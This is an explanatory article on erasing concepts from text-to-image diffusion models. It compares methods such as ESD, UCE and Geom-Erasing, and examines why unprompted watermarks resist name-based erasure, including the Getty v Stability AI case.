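# Explicit and implicit concepts in image-model unlearning: why erasing a name can leave the images

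## What it means to erase a concept from an image model

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, means changing a trained image model, or the way it samples, so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, called the target concept. The target can be a painter's style, a cartoon character, a real person's face, a class of objects such as garbage trucks, or a category as broad as nudity. The model should still draw everything else as it did before. Erasure can fail by leaving some of the target content in place (under-erasure) or by removing other content too (over-erasure).

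Developers could instead remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a version of the openly released text-to-image model that much erasure research still uses. The filtering also worked only partially. On a set of 4,703 prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older version 1.4 and in 417 from the filtered 2.0. Filtering the model's output instead takes much less computing, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch that filter off.

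Most erasure methods take a word or short phrase as their target, such as "Van Gogh", "nudity" or "French horn". What they can erase depends on how the model uses the words in a prompt to generate an image.

### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, the developers add random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a little of the prediction, and repeats this for a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) paired the denoising network with an autoencoder. One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers,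 called the latent, and the other half expands the finished latent back into pixels.

The prompt goes through a text encoder, a separate network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training gives a picture and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

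Text and image then meet in the cross-attention layers. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query vector $q$. Each token embedding $c$ supplies a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices that the model learned in training. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

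where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between a region and each token into weights that sum to 1, and the region receives the average of the tokens' values under those weights. So the key decides where in the image a word acts, and the value decides what it contributes there.

Self-attention layers, which relate regions of the image to each other, also shape objects. Gandikota and Materzyńska's team compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The self-attention layers contributed to the car in both pictures, but the cross-attention layers contributed only when the prompt contained the word.

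One more ingredient makes the image follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each sampling step the program then runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, p) - \epsilon(x_t)].$$

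Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon(x_t,p)$ is the noise prediction given the prompt $p$, $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the prediction given an empty prompt, and $\alpha > 1$ is the guidance scale. The bracketed term is how much the prompt changes the prediction. A higher $\alpha$ improves quality but reduces variety.

### Subtracting the name while sampling

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides erasure methods into those that intervene during sampling, those that train the model further, and those that edit its weights directly.

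A negative prompt is the simplest intervention during sampling. The user writes down what should not appear, and the program puts those words, $n$, where the guidance formula has the empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, n) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, p) - \epsilon(x_t, n)].$$

Every step now pushes the image toward $p$ and away from $n$. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the attention of individual words through 30 sampling steps. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, its attention settled on the woman's head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth. The paper explains that the two predictions cancel, but the subtraction can remove an object only after the negative prompt's attention has settled on the place where the ordinary prompt is producing it. If that happens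 late, the object has already formed. A negative prompt applied only at the very start can even add the object it was meant to remove. In one of the paper's examples, using "glasses" as a negative prompt during the first three steps put glasses into a picture that had none without it.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) refines the same idea for unsafe content. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, kept the empty prompt as the baseline and added a separate safety term:

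$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,p) - \epsilon(x_t) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu \cdot [\epsilon(x_t, S) - \epsilon(x_t)].$$

$S$ is a fixed text that lists unwanted things, including hate, violence, nudity, blood and weapons. Users can target another concept by adding a word to the list. The factor $\mu$ is set entry by entry and is zero wherever the prompt's prediction already exceeds the prediction for $S$ by a set threshold, so SLD leaves harmless parts of the image mostly unchanged. SLD also skips the safety term for the first few steps to keep the overall composition.

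Neither technique touches the weights. Someone with a copy of the model can simply run it without them.

### Training the name away

Gandikota and Materzyńska's team moved the subtraction into the model itself. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy until its prediction for the target's name $c$ matches

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)],$$

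where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is guidance with the sign reversed: on being given the name, the new model heads away from whatever the name used to add. The training takes 1,000 small updates and needs no images, since the model generates its own half-finished ones from the name.

The effect of an erasure depends on which weights the training changes. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which ties the effect to the word. It removes Van Gogh's style when his name is in the prompt and barely affects other painters' styles. The variant ESD-u changes the other layers instead, so the erasure works even when the prompt doesn't contain the word. That is useful for nudity, but using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh also removed parts of his style from images in the manner of many other artists. A method can thus use a name to find its target and still have effects well beyond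 the name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline, now for flow-matching models, a newer family of image generators.

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also fine-tunes the model, but it trains the network to shrink the attention maps $a$ that belong to the target's tokens, with the loss $\sum \|a\|^2$ over all cross-attention layers. Some targets need as few as 35 updates, which take about 30 seconds. The method requires a few reference images. If no word describes the target well, it can first learn an artificial embedding from those images and then suppress that embedding.

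They define forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which means breaking the link between the words and the picture. They also note that nobody can list every prompt and synonym related to a concept, which is a serious problem for a method that works by breaking those links.

### Rewriting what the name means

The quickest methods require no training. Since $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn text embeddings into keys and values by matrix multiplication, one can solve directly for new matrices that give one embedding the keys and values of another. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) first did this for text-to-image models in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used their method, TIME, to make the model draw blue roses for prompts that contain "roses" but no color. The matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit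 takes about 0.4 seconds.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, generalised TIME into Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which many later papers use as a baseline. UCE takes a set $E$ of embeddings to change and a set $P$ of embeddings to protect, and finds the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c \in E} \|W'c - Wc_*\|^2 + \sum_{r \in P} \|W'r - Wr\|^2.$$

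$W$ is the old matrix and $c_*$ is the embedding of the anchor concept, which the target's name now leads to. The anchor was "art" for the artist Kelly McKernan and the empty prompt for nudity. The first sum redirects the targets, the second holds the protected concepts in place, and a formula gives the exact solution in one step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Later methods can make more edits at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) credits MACE with up to 100 simultaneous erasures and EMCID with over 1,000 modifications.

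### What the edit does to other prompts

Because these edits are linear, one can work out by hand what they do to every other prompt. Take a single target with embedding $c$, write $v = Wc_*$ for the output it should get, and use TIME's loss, which has no protected list and only a general penalty for changing the matrix:

$$\min_{W'} \; \|W'c - v\|^2 + \lambda\|W' - W\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W'(cc^\top + \lambda I) = vc^\top + \lambda W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the solution is

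$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}.$$

Now feed in some other embedding $x$:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{c^\top x}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,(v - Wc).$$

The bracket on the right is the shift from the target's old output to the anchor's. Every other embedding's output changes by this shift multiplied by the fraction in front. If $c$ and $x$ have length 1 and $\lambda$ is small, that fraction is approximately the cosine between them.

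Suppose the target is "cat" and the cosines are as follows. They are invented for the illustration.

| Prompt | Cosine to "cat" | Should it go? | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kitten" | 0.8 | yes | 80% |
| "lynx" | 0.8 | no | 80% |
| "a small pet that purrs" | 0.3 | yes | 30% |
| "teapot" | 0.3 | no | 30% |

An embedding with cosine 0.8 moves 80% of the way and one with cosine 0.3 moves 30%, whether or not it should be erased. The lynx therefore moves about as far as the kitten, and the purring pet moves only slightly farther than the teapot. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the order stays the same and no value of $\lambda$ separates the kitten from the lynx. At TIME's setting of 0.1, the shares fall to 73% and 27%, and the target itself moves only 91% of the way.

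UCE's protected list can partly limit an edit's effect on neighbouring concepts. If "lynx" is on the list and $\lambda$ is close to zero, the solution leaves "lynx" where it was and moves "cat" all the way. How far "kitten" moves then depends on how close it is to "lynx". If their cosine is 0.6, "kitten" gets 89% of the shift applied to "cat"; if it is 0.8, only 44%. Protecting a neighbour can therefore also protect a concept that should have been erased, and the editor has to think of the neighbour to list it.

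Sun and Yu's team object to the additive form of such edits because it changes the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, as well as their directions. They instead rotate the whole layer, so that $W' = RW$ for a rotation-like (orthogonal) matrix $R$, which preserves the angles between the weight vectors. In their small demonstration with "cat", rotating each weight vector separately badly degraded the images, while one shared rotation changed the cat without such severe degradation. But a rotation also preserves distances, so the layer's outputs for "kitten" and "lynx" remain exactly as close to its output for "cat" as they were before the edit. A rotation can therefore move the cat's output exactly onto its anchor and keep the lynx's output exactly in place only if the anchor is as far from the lynx's output as the cat's output was.

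Real models are more complicated than the table. A text encoder processes the whole prompt, so "cat" in "a cat asleep on a piano" has a different embedding from "cat" alone. Orgad and Kawar's team rely on this to turn roses blue. They discard the embedding of "blue" and keep that of "roses", which already contains information about the colour. The arithmetic also covers only the keys and values. A softmax, many further layers and dozens of sampling steps follow, so 80% of the shift may change the image completely or make no noticeable difference.

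However, edits do spread, both to prompts they should change and to ones they should not. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests TIME on 104 edits, such as "a dog" to "a green dog", each with related prompts that should change too ("a puppy") and nearby prompts that should not ("a cat"). The share of images showing the new attribute rose from 12% to 69% on the related prompts, while the share keeping their old look fell from 90% to 68% on the nearby ones. These edits change attributes rather than erase concepts, but the mathematics is the same.

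Papers on erasure usually check for damage with two general scores. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones by comparing the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network computes. A lower FID is better. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the CLIP score for judging captions. It is the rescaled cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text, and a higher score means a better match.

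By these measures, UCE preserves the model well after erasing 100 artists but breaks it after erasing 500. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the unedited model had an FID of 14.49 and a CLIP score of 31.32. The scores were 15.09 and 30.08 with 100 artists erased, and 72.40 and 21.06 with 500. But both scores average over ordinary captions, so a model edited to erase cats could keep an excellent FID even if it could no longer draw a lynx, or still drew a cat when the prompt described one without naming it.

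### Three things called "implicit"

A target concept is explicit when the prompt names it and the model draws it. The methods above suit that case. Researchers use "implicit" for several situations in which targeting the name is not enough to erase the concept, and these have different causes.

The first is content that the prompt does not specify but the model generates anyway, such as a watermark across a picture of a living room. *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls these implicit concepts. It argues that existing methods fail to remove them because those methods depend on the model recognising the concept by name, and the methods' formulas support this. Negative prompts, SLD and ESD all use the difference that the name makes to the noise prediction. If the word "watermark" makes no difference where the watermark appears, they have nothing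 useful to subtract. Forget-Me-Not has no attention to the name to shrink, and UCE changes the meaning of a word that was never in the prompt.

A prompt can also be implicit, evoking the target by description or association without naming it, as when "starry night" brings back Van Gogh's style. Here the model does connect the text with the content, but the name was only one of many connections. Broader targets make the problem worse. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look different and come from different words, so no single direction in the embedding space covers them. Like the purring pets in the table, such prompts are too far from the name for the edit to affect them.

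Finally, a category name covers its subtypes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines the set to be erased as the target and everything below it in a hierarchy, so erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars. A prompt for a car names the car explicitly but only implies that it is a vehicle.

These categories are not always distinct. Liu and Chen's team counts both unsafe images and watermarks as implicit concepts, and tests on the same collection of prompts that Cai and Lu's team uses for broad concepts. It can be hard to tell whether a particular violent image resulted from a cue in the prompt. TIME uses "implicit" in another sense. Its "implicit assumptions" are details a model fills in when the prompt doesn't specify them, such as the red of a rose, and most of them are harmless.

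Geom-Erasing, the method that Liu and Chen's team propose, addresses the first situation, in which content appears without being requested. It uses an outside detector to locate the unwanted content in each image and adds that location to the training captions. The "geometry" in its name refers to this location, whereas Sun and Yu's team use the word for angles between embeddings or weights. Geom-Erasing isn't designed to catch paraphrases of a painter's name, or cars after someone has erased vehicles.

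## Watermarks that no prompt asks for

Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes adds a watermark to an image even when the prompt doesn't mention one. To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues generated images from the captions of web photographs that had no watermark. A detector found watermarks in 11.13% of the results. The prompts look ordinary, if a little like stock-photo listings. The watermarked examples in the paper came from captions about luxury villas on Koh Samui, a baby boy in business clothes with his laptop, and a Scottish football match.

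Liu and colleagues define an implicit concept as anything the model generates that the prompt doesn't specify. Taken literally, this would cover most of what is in any picture, since a prompt for a living room rarely lists the curtains, but the paper deals only with unwanted content. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the model connects the content with a word. The claim that Stable Diffusion fails to connect watermarks with the word "watermark" is separate, and Liu and colleagues tested it in two ways.

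### Asking for a watermark

In the first test, across 1,000 samples, images were no more likely to have a watermark when the prompt contained the word "watermark" (correlation r = −0.08, p = 0.21). A prompt for a long-haired tuxedo kitten that ended in "watermark" produced an image without one, while a prompt about a man throwing a fishing net, which didn't include the word, produced a watermarked image.

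Those figures don't fit together. The usual test statistic for a correlation is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

which for r = −0.08 and n = 1,000 comes to about −2.5. That gives a p-value near 0.01, which most researchers would call significant. A p-value of 0.21 would fit about 250 samples. Perhaps the 1,000 images came from 250 prompts, or perhaps one of the numbers is a misprint.

The effect is small either way. If half the prompts contained the word and 11% of all the images had a watermark, a correlation of −0.08 would mean watermarks on about 8.5% of the images made with the word and 13.5% of those made without it. So if the word has any effect, it makes a watermark slightly less likely.

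Watermarks that appear regardless of the prompt are a serious problem for erasure methods that learn from pairs of images, one with the target and one without. For a French horn, one can make such pairs by including the horn in one prompt and leaving it out of the other. But if 11% of images have a watermark whatever the prompt says, the same approach would produce the intended watermark pair only about 10% of the time. Another 10% of the pairs would be reversed, and in the remaining 80%, either both images or neither would have a watermark. Training on these pairs would teach the model very little about watermarks. Liu and colleagues count ESD among the methods with this problem because it trains on what the model generates from the target's name.

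The second test mapped which parts of a watermarked image responded to the word "watermark" in the model's last cross-attention layer. The image came from the prompt "looking at mauna kea from the slopes of mauna loa". The attention did not fall on the watermark in either the original model or one edited with Forget-Me-Not. Negative prompts and SLD gave much the same map as the original model. All three methods would therefore suppress something other than the watermark. A map of one image in one layer is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the first test.

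### Captions that leave the watermark out

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in the training captions: many training images have a watermark, and their captions don't mention it.

Watermarks could appear unprompted because the network learns the distribution $p(\text{image} \mid \text{caption})$, and a watermark is part of the image. If a third of the training photographs captioned "condo for rent" have an agency's watermark, the network makes the smallest errors in predicting the noise by treating a watermark as something that about a third of such pictures have. It doesn't learn to associate the word "watermark" with the mark, because the captions of the watermarked photographs leave the word out.

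To test the conjecture, they built the Implicit Concept Dataset (ICD), which consists of three collections of captioned images for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion.

| Unwanted content | Images | Share with that content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR codes | 833 | 25% | Cartoon pictures of Pokémon |
| Watermarks | 160,000 | 50% | Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images with captions |
| Text | 1,000,000 | 100% | LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion |

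The watermarks and the text were already in the images. In the watermark collection, an image counted as watermarked only if a classifier was at least 90% confident, and none of the captions contains the word "watermark". Liu and colleagues added the QR codes themselves, pasting real codes onto the cartoons at random positions, sometimes over the character. Each code's sides were between a quarter and half the length of the image. In the appendix, the size of the QR collection is given as 802 images rather than 833. Each collection also has test images without the unwanted content.

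They measure the outcome with the Implicit Concept Ratio (ICR), the share of images that contain the implicit concept. A detector does the counting, so its errors affect the ICR. A detector that caught 90% of watermarks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean images would give an ICR of 11% when the true share was 7%.

Fine-tuning on the watermark collection raised the ICR from 11.13% to 30.40%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on images without watermarks, the ICR fell to 7.13%. Some of that 7.13% may be false positives, and some may be left over from the original training. The supplement to their paper covers other proportions of watermarked training images and shows that the retrained model produced more watermarks as the proportion rose.

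The FID improved from 9.05 to 7.59 during the same fine-tuning that nearly tripled the watermarks, because the model got better at imitating web photographs in general and this outweighed the damage from the watermarks. In the FID, that damage was visible only by comparison with fine-tuning on clean images, which gave a still better score of 6.93.

The other two collections are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on cartoons, a quarter of which had QR codes, the model put a code on 74.59% of its images. After fine-tuning on images that all contained text, it put text on 71.84%. If the model had reproduced the proportions in its training data, the figures would have been near 25% and 100%. The paper doesn't explain either difference. The QR collection is tiny and its codes are large and look much alike, so the model may have learned to draw them faster than it learned which images shouldn't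 have them.

These experiments show that watermarks in the training images lead to watermarks in the output. They don't show that the captions matter, because the watermarks might appear even if the captions mentioned every one. The closest test of this is in the Geom-Erasing experiments, where Liu and colleagues added the concept's name to the captions of the watermarked images and changed nothing else. The ICR fell from 30.40% to 17.04%, more than half of the way to the 7.13% that clean training images gave. Captions that omit the watermark therefore seem to explain a good part of the problem, but not all of it.

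They also write that a model trained on the ICD is unaware of the unwanted content, citing the appendix. The appendix reports only the ICR and the FID, so it shows how often the retrained model draws a watermark but not what the model does with the word "watermark".

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The stock photography company Getty Images puts a translucent watermark on the pictures on its websites, with its own name or that of its subsidiary iStock. Several versions of Stable Diffusion learned to imitate these watermarks. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, and in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) the English High Court held that some of the imitations infringed Getty's trade marks.

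The win was narrow because Mrs Justice Joanna Smith based the finding on a few specific images, including a Japanese temple garden from version 2.1 with an imitation Getty watermark. She wrote that it was impossible to know how many similar images users had generated. She dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*. The appeal, which Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed in 2026, is about copyright, not the watermarks.

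So a company can be liable for content that its users never requested and didn't want. Getty had eight real-world examples with the full prompt, and none of the prompts contained either of its brand names. One was "photo of two girls hugging". Stability could have blocked every prompt containing "Getty Images" or "iStock" without preventing any of the eight examples.

Some phrases did produce watermarks. Versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 produced iStock watermarks for prompts containing "vector art", and these versions as well as 2.0 and 2.1 produced Getty watermarks for prompts containing "news photo". In October 2022 one user told Getty about a prompt that gave an iStock watermark on "well over 50%" of the images. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that implicit concepts "cannot be controllably generated". They showed that the word "watermark" doesn't control watermarks,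 but other phrases can. Those phrases fit the conjecture about captions, since they describe the pictures that stock agencies sell, not the watermark. They still wouldn't be much use for making training pairs, because adding "vector art" to a prompt also changes the style of the whole picture, so the two images would differ in far more than the watermark.

Users disagreed about whether negative prompts helped. One wrote on Reddit that putting "watermark" or "text" in the negative prompt usually removed the watermark. Another still had "awful lots of watermarks" after doing this, and the user who had asked for the temple garden was left with a ghostly stamp. These are anecdotes about several versions of the model, but they suggest that including the word sometimes helps.

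The two sides' technical experts broadly agreed that the model generates the watermark because it trained on images that contained it, and that the likelihood depends on the prompt and on how often the watermark occurred in the training data. They added that the watermark probably had to occur on many different images with different captions. Training on many copies of one photograph would have made the model memorise the whole photograph, not just the watermark. The experts did not discuss whether the captions mentioned the watermark.

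The High Court also heard evidence on how common the watermarks are, which gives context for the 11% figure. Stability ran 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of real users' prompts through four versions of the model, making 4,000 requests to each. None of the images had a Getty or iStock watermark. If each prompt counts as one trial, zero in 1,000 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The experts thought the test probably underestimated the problem, because the collection leans toward artists' prompts.

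The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues counted any watermark, while Stability's test counted only imitations of two brands. Liu and colleagues also used version 1.5, which was neither at issue in the case nor among the four versions Stability tested. Their prompts were web captions, like those the model had trained on. The 11% rate therefore applies to prompts that resemble web captions, and people who ask for fantasy paintings may hardly ever see a watermark. Before the first public release, a Stability employee had reported watermarks on about one in every 20 to 25 architectural renderings.

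The ICR also differs from the court's test because it counts any image in which a detector finds a watermark, whereas a trade mark claim requires the watermark to resemble the brand. The judge noted that a "splodge" or a heavily distorted word was unlikely to be enough. Many of the generated watermarks were distorted in this way, so a model could have a high ICR and still produce few images that a trade mark owner could sue over.

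Stability's attempts to fix the problem are further evidence that it comes from the training data. From version 1.2 on, the developers left out images that a classifier judged more likely than not to have a watermark, but enough watermarked images got through that the model kept producing watermarks. In February 2023, an employee wrote that a model in training still generated clearly visible watermarks, and that this was to be expected because they were in "half of the data". A month later, a colleague reported that an early version of the next model, SD XL, put a watermark on every other image.

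The company then removed more of the watermarked images before releasing SD XL. Only a developer still training a model can use this remedy, but it seems to have worked well in this case. The judge found no evidence that ordinary users of SD XL or of the later version 1.6 had ever generated a Getty or iStock watermark. Getty's side tried 2,600 times to produce one with prompts designed for the purpose and failed. Separate experiments did produce four watermarks, one from SD XL and three from version 1.6, with prompts that Getty's side had copied or adapted from its own captions.

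## Geom-Erasing: telling the model where the unwanted content is

Geom-Erasing keeps images with unwanted content, such as watermarks, in the training data and adds the content's name and location to their captions. Stability AI instead removed watermarked images from its training data. The "geometry" in Geom-Erasing refers to position in the picture, not the angles between weight vectors that Sun and colleagues study.

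Liu and colleagues apply the method in two situations. In the first, a user fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on an image collection that contains QR codes, watermarks or text, and wants the model to imitate everything else about it. In the second, the model already produces watermarks, and the user wants to remove them without changing its weights. The captions change in the same way in both situations, but the method removes far more of the unwanted content when the user fine-tunes the whole model.

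### Putting a position into a caption

Adding "watermark" to a caption is easy, but ordinary words are a clumsy way to specify which pixels the watermark covers. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), several of whom later worked on Geom-Erasing, had already solved this problem in *GeoDiffusion*. They wanted to generate street scenes with cars and pedestrians in chosen places, as training images for object detectors. They laid a grid over the image and added one new word per cell, called a location token, to the text encoder's vocabulary. Three words then describe a box: the kind of object, the token for the cell with the box's top left corner, and the token for the cell with its bottom right corner. The model learns what the location tokens mean by fine-tuning on photographs with known boxes.

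A diffusion model can learn, at least roughly, which part of the picture such a token refers to. On the 512-pixel images, a detector looking for the requested objects reached an average precision of 31.8 out of 100, compared with 22.6 on images from ControlNet, a popular method for controlling layout, and 48.2 on real photographs.

Geom-Erasing takes over the tokens but lists every cell that the unwanted content covers, instead of two corners. The procedure for fine-tuning is:

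- A detector examines each training image and returns a position and a confidence.
- If the confidence is below a threshold, the caption stays as it was. Otherwise the program appends the name of the content ("QR code") and the location tokens of the covered cells.
- The model trains on the new captions as usual, by predicting noise, but errors in the marked cells are supposed to count for less.
- To generate an image, the user gives an ordinary prompt, and the program puts the name and a selection of location tokens into the negative prompt.

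Suppose an image is 512 pixels wide and high and is divided into 64-pixel cells, which makes an 8 × 8 grid. The detector finds a QR code with its top left corner at (300, 310) and its bottom right corner at (420, 440). Measured in cells, the code runs from 4.7 to 6.6 horizontally and from 4.8 to 6.9 vertically. It therefore overlaps columns 4 to 6 and rows 4 to 6 (counting from zero), which is 9 of the 64 cells. Geom-Erasing appends "QR code" and nine location tokens to the caption "a red fish with a gold crown on its head".

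The code measures 120 by 130 pixels and the nine marked cells together measure 192 by 192, so more than half of the marked area is ordinary picture. The published formulas also handle edges inconsistently. Read literally, the caption formula includes an extra row and column and gives 16 tokens, while the loss formula counts nine cells, which is the number the code touches.

The detector depends on the type of content. According to the supplement, Liu's team trained a QR code detector on a public dataset and used PP-OCRv3, an existing text reader, for text. For watermarks they used a classifier from LAION, the group behind Stable Diffusion's training data. The classifier only labels the image as a whole, so they located the watermark using its activation map, which shows the regions that contributed most to the label. They marked the highest-scoring cells, by default 72 cells of a 32 × 32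 grid. The watermark images are 256 pixels wide, so each cell is 8 pixels wide and corresponds to one position in Stable Diffusion's compressed latent.

### A formula that does the opposite of the text

The reason for weighting the loss is that nobody needs the model to draw good QR codes. Write $T$ for the number of cells, $K$ for the number of marked ones and $\alpha$ for how much a marked cell should count relative to an unmarked one. If the weights have to sum to $T$, so that the loss keeps its overall size, they must be

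$$w_{\text{inside}} = \frac{\alpha T}{\alpha K + (T-K)}, \qquad w_{\text{outside}} = \frac{T}{\alpha K + (T-K)}.$$

With $T = 64$, $K = 9$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the denominator is 57.25. Marked cells get a weight of 0.28 and the others get 1.12.

But the paper prints a different formula:

$$w_{\text{inside}} = \frac{T}{K + \alpha (T-K)}, \qquad w_{\text{outside}} = \frac{\alpha T}{K + \alpha (T-K)}.$$

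The same numbers now give 2.81 inside and 0.70 outside, so the QR code counts four times as much as the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and under the printed formula all three values raise the weight of the unwanted content. Only an $\alpha$ above 1 would lower it, and $\alpha = 4$ would give the intended 0.28 and 1.12. The equation is the same in the October 2023 version, *Geom-Erasing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), as in the published paper, so it isn't a typesetting slip from the last round of edits.

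Perhaps the code is right and the equation is wrong, or the reported values of $\alpha$ are the inverse of those in the equation. The formula also resembles the one in *GeoDiffusion*, where the marked areas were the cars and pedestrians and were supposed to count for more, so it may have been taken from there along with the tokens.

The experiments don't show which version of the weights Liu and colleagues used. When they applied the weights without changing the captions, the Implicit Concept Ratio (ICR) for watermarks fell only from 30.40% to 29.38%. It should have fallen much further if watermarked cells counted for about a quarter as much, much as if the training data had contained fewer watermarks, and it should have risen if those cells counted for more. Image quality did improve, with the FID going from 7.59 to 6.46. The choice of version matters little once the captions contain the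 name and the location, because adding the weights then lowers the ICR only from 7.36% to 7.23%.

### Fine-tuning on contaminated images

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each of their three contaminated collections and compared Geom-Erasing with four older methods. The table gives the ICR in percent.

| Method | QR codes | Watermarks | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.59 | 30.40 | 71.84 |
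| Forget-Me-Not | 80.42 | 30.76 | 74.75 |
| SLD, "strong" setting | 70.25 | 32.56 | 66.08 |
| Negative prompt | 59.64 | 27.71 | 65.63 |
| ESD | 17.64 | 28.98 | 38.08 |
| Geom-Erasing | 5.38 | 5.02 | 13.48 |

The older methods have almost no effect on watermarks, and two make them slightly more common. They do somewhat better on the other collections. Putting "QR code" in the negative prompt removes a fifth of the codes, so the model must connect those words with the codes to some extent, even though none of the cartoon captions mentioned QR codes.

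ESD comes closest to Geom-Erasing on QR codes, but it raises the FID from 65.82 to 90.97, which means much worse pictures. Liu and colleagues explain that most of the images ESD steers the model away from now have a QR code on them, so ESD removes other content along with the codes. Geom-Erasing lowers the FID to 41.41. Part of that improvement comes simply from removing the codes, which makes the pictures more like the test images, since those have none. The collection also has only about 160 test images, which is few for a reliable FID.

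The comparison is uneven in that the older methods receive only a name, while Geom-Erasing receives a detector's output for every training image and influences the fine-tuning itself. Anyone with a good enough detector could also use it to remove the contaminated images. For watermarks, training on clean images alone gave an ICR of 7.13%, and Geom-Erasing did about as well or slightly better.

That result is still useful to many users, because filtering discards data. The clean run had 160,000 unwatermarked images, as many as the whole contaminated collection, whereas filtering that collection would leave only 80,000. Every image in the text collection has text on it, so filtering would leave none. The case for Geom-Erasing is strongest there, although its ICR there is also the highest of the three.

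### Why the location helps

Liu and colleagues took the method apart on the watermark collection. Each row below is a separate model or way of sampling from it.

| What the captions and sampling include | ICR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 30.40 | 7.59 |
| Name | 17.04 | 7.06 |
| Location tokens | 11.18 | 6.97 |
| Name and location tokens | 7.36 | 6.81 |
| The same, with the loss weights | 7.23 | 6.42 |
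| The same, with the name as negative prompt | 7.03 | 6.15 |
| The same, with location tokens in the negative prompt too | 5.02 | 6.99 |
| Clean training images | 7.13 | 6.93 |

The rewritten captions account for most of the improvement, lowering the ICR from 30.40% to 7.36%. An ordinary prompt is enough to get this benefit, without a negative prompt. The October 2023 version of the method had no negative prompt, and its reported results for QR codes and text are the same as those in the published paper.

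Captions matter a lot, but adding only the name to them left 17.04%, and adding only the location tokens did better. It makes sense that captions matter, because if every watermarked image has "watermark" in its caption, captions without the word go only with clean images, and a prompt without the word should give a clean image. That reasoning doesn't explain why the name alone wasn't enough, or why the location tokens alone did better.

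A likely reason is that the tokens let the model compare parts of the same image. Each watermarked image has some cells with both a token and a watermark, and many with neither. With only the name, the model has to compare images that have the word with images that don't, and these differ in many ways besides the watermark.

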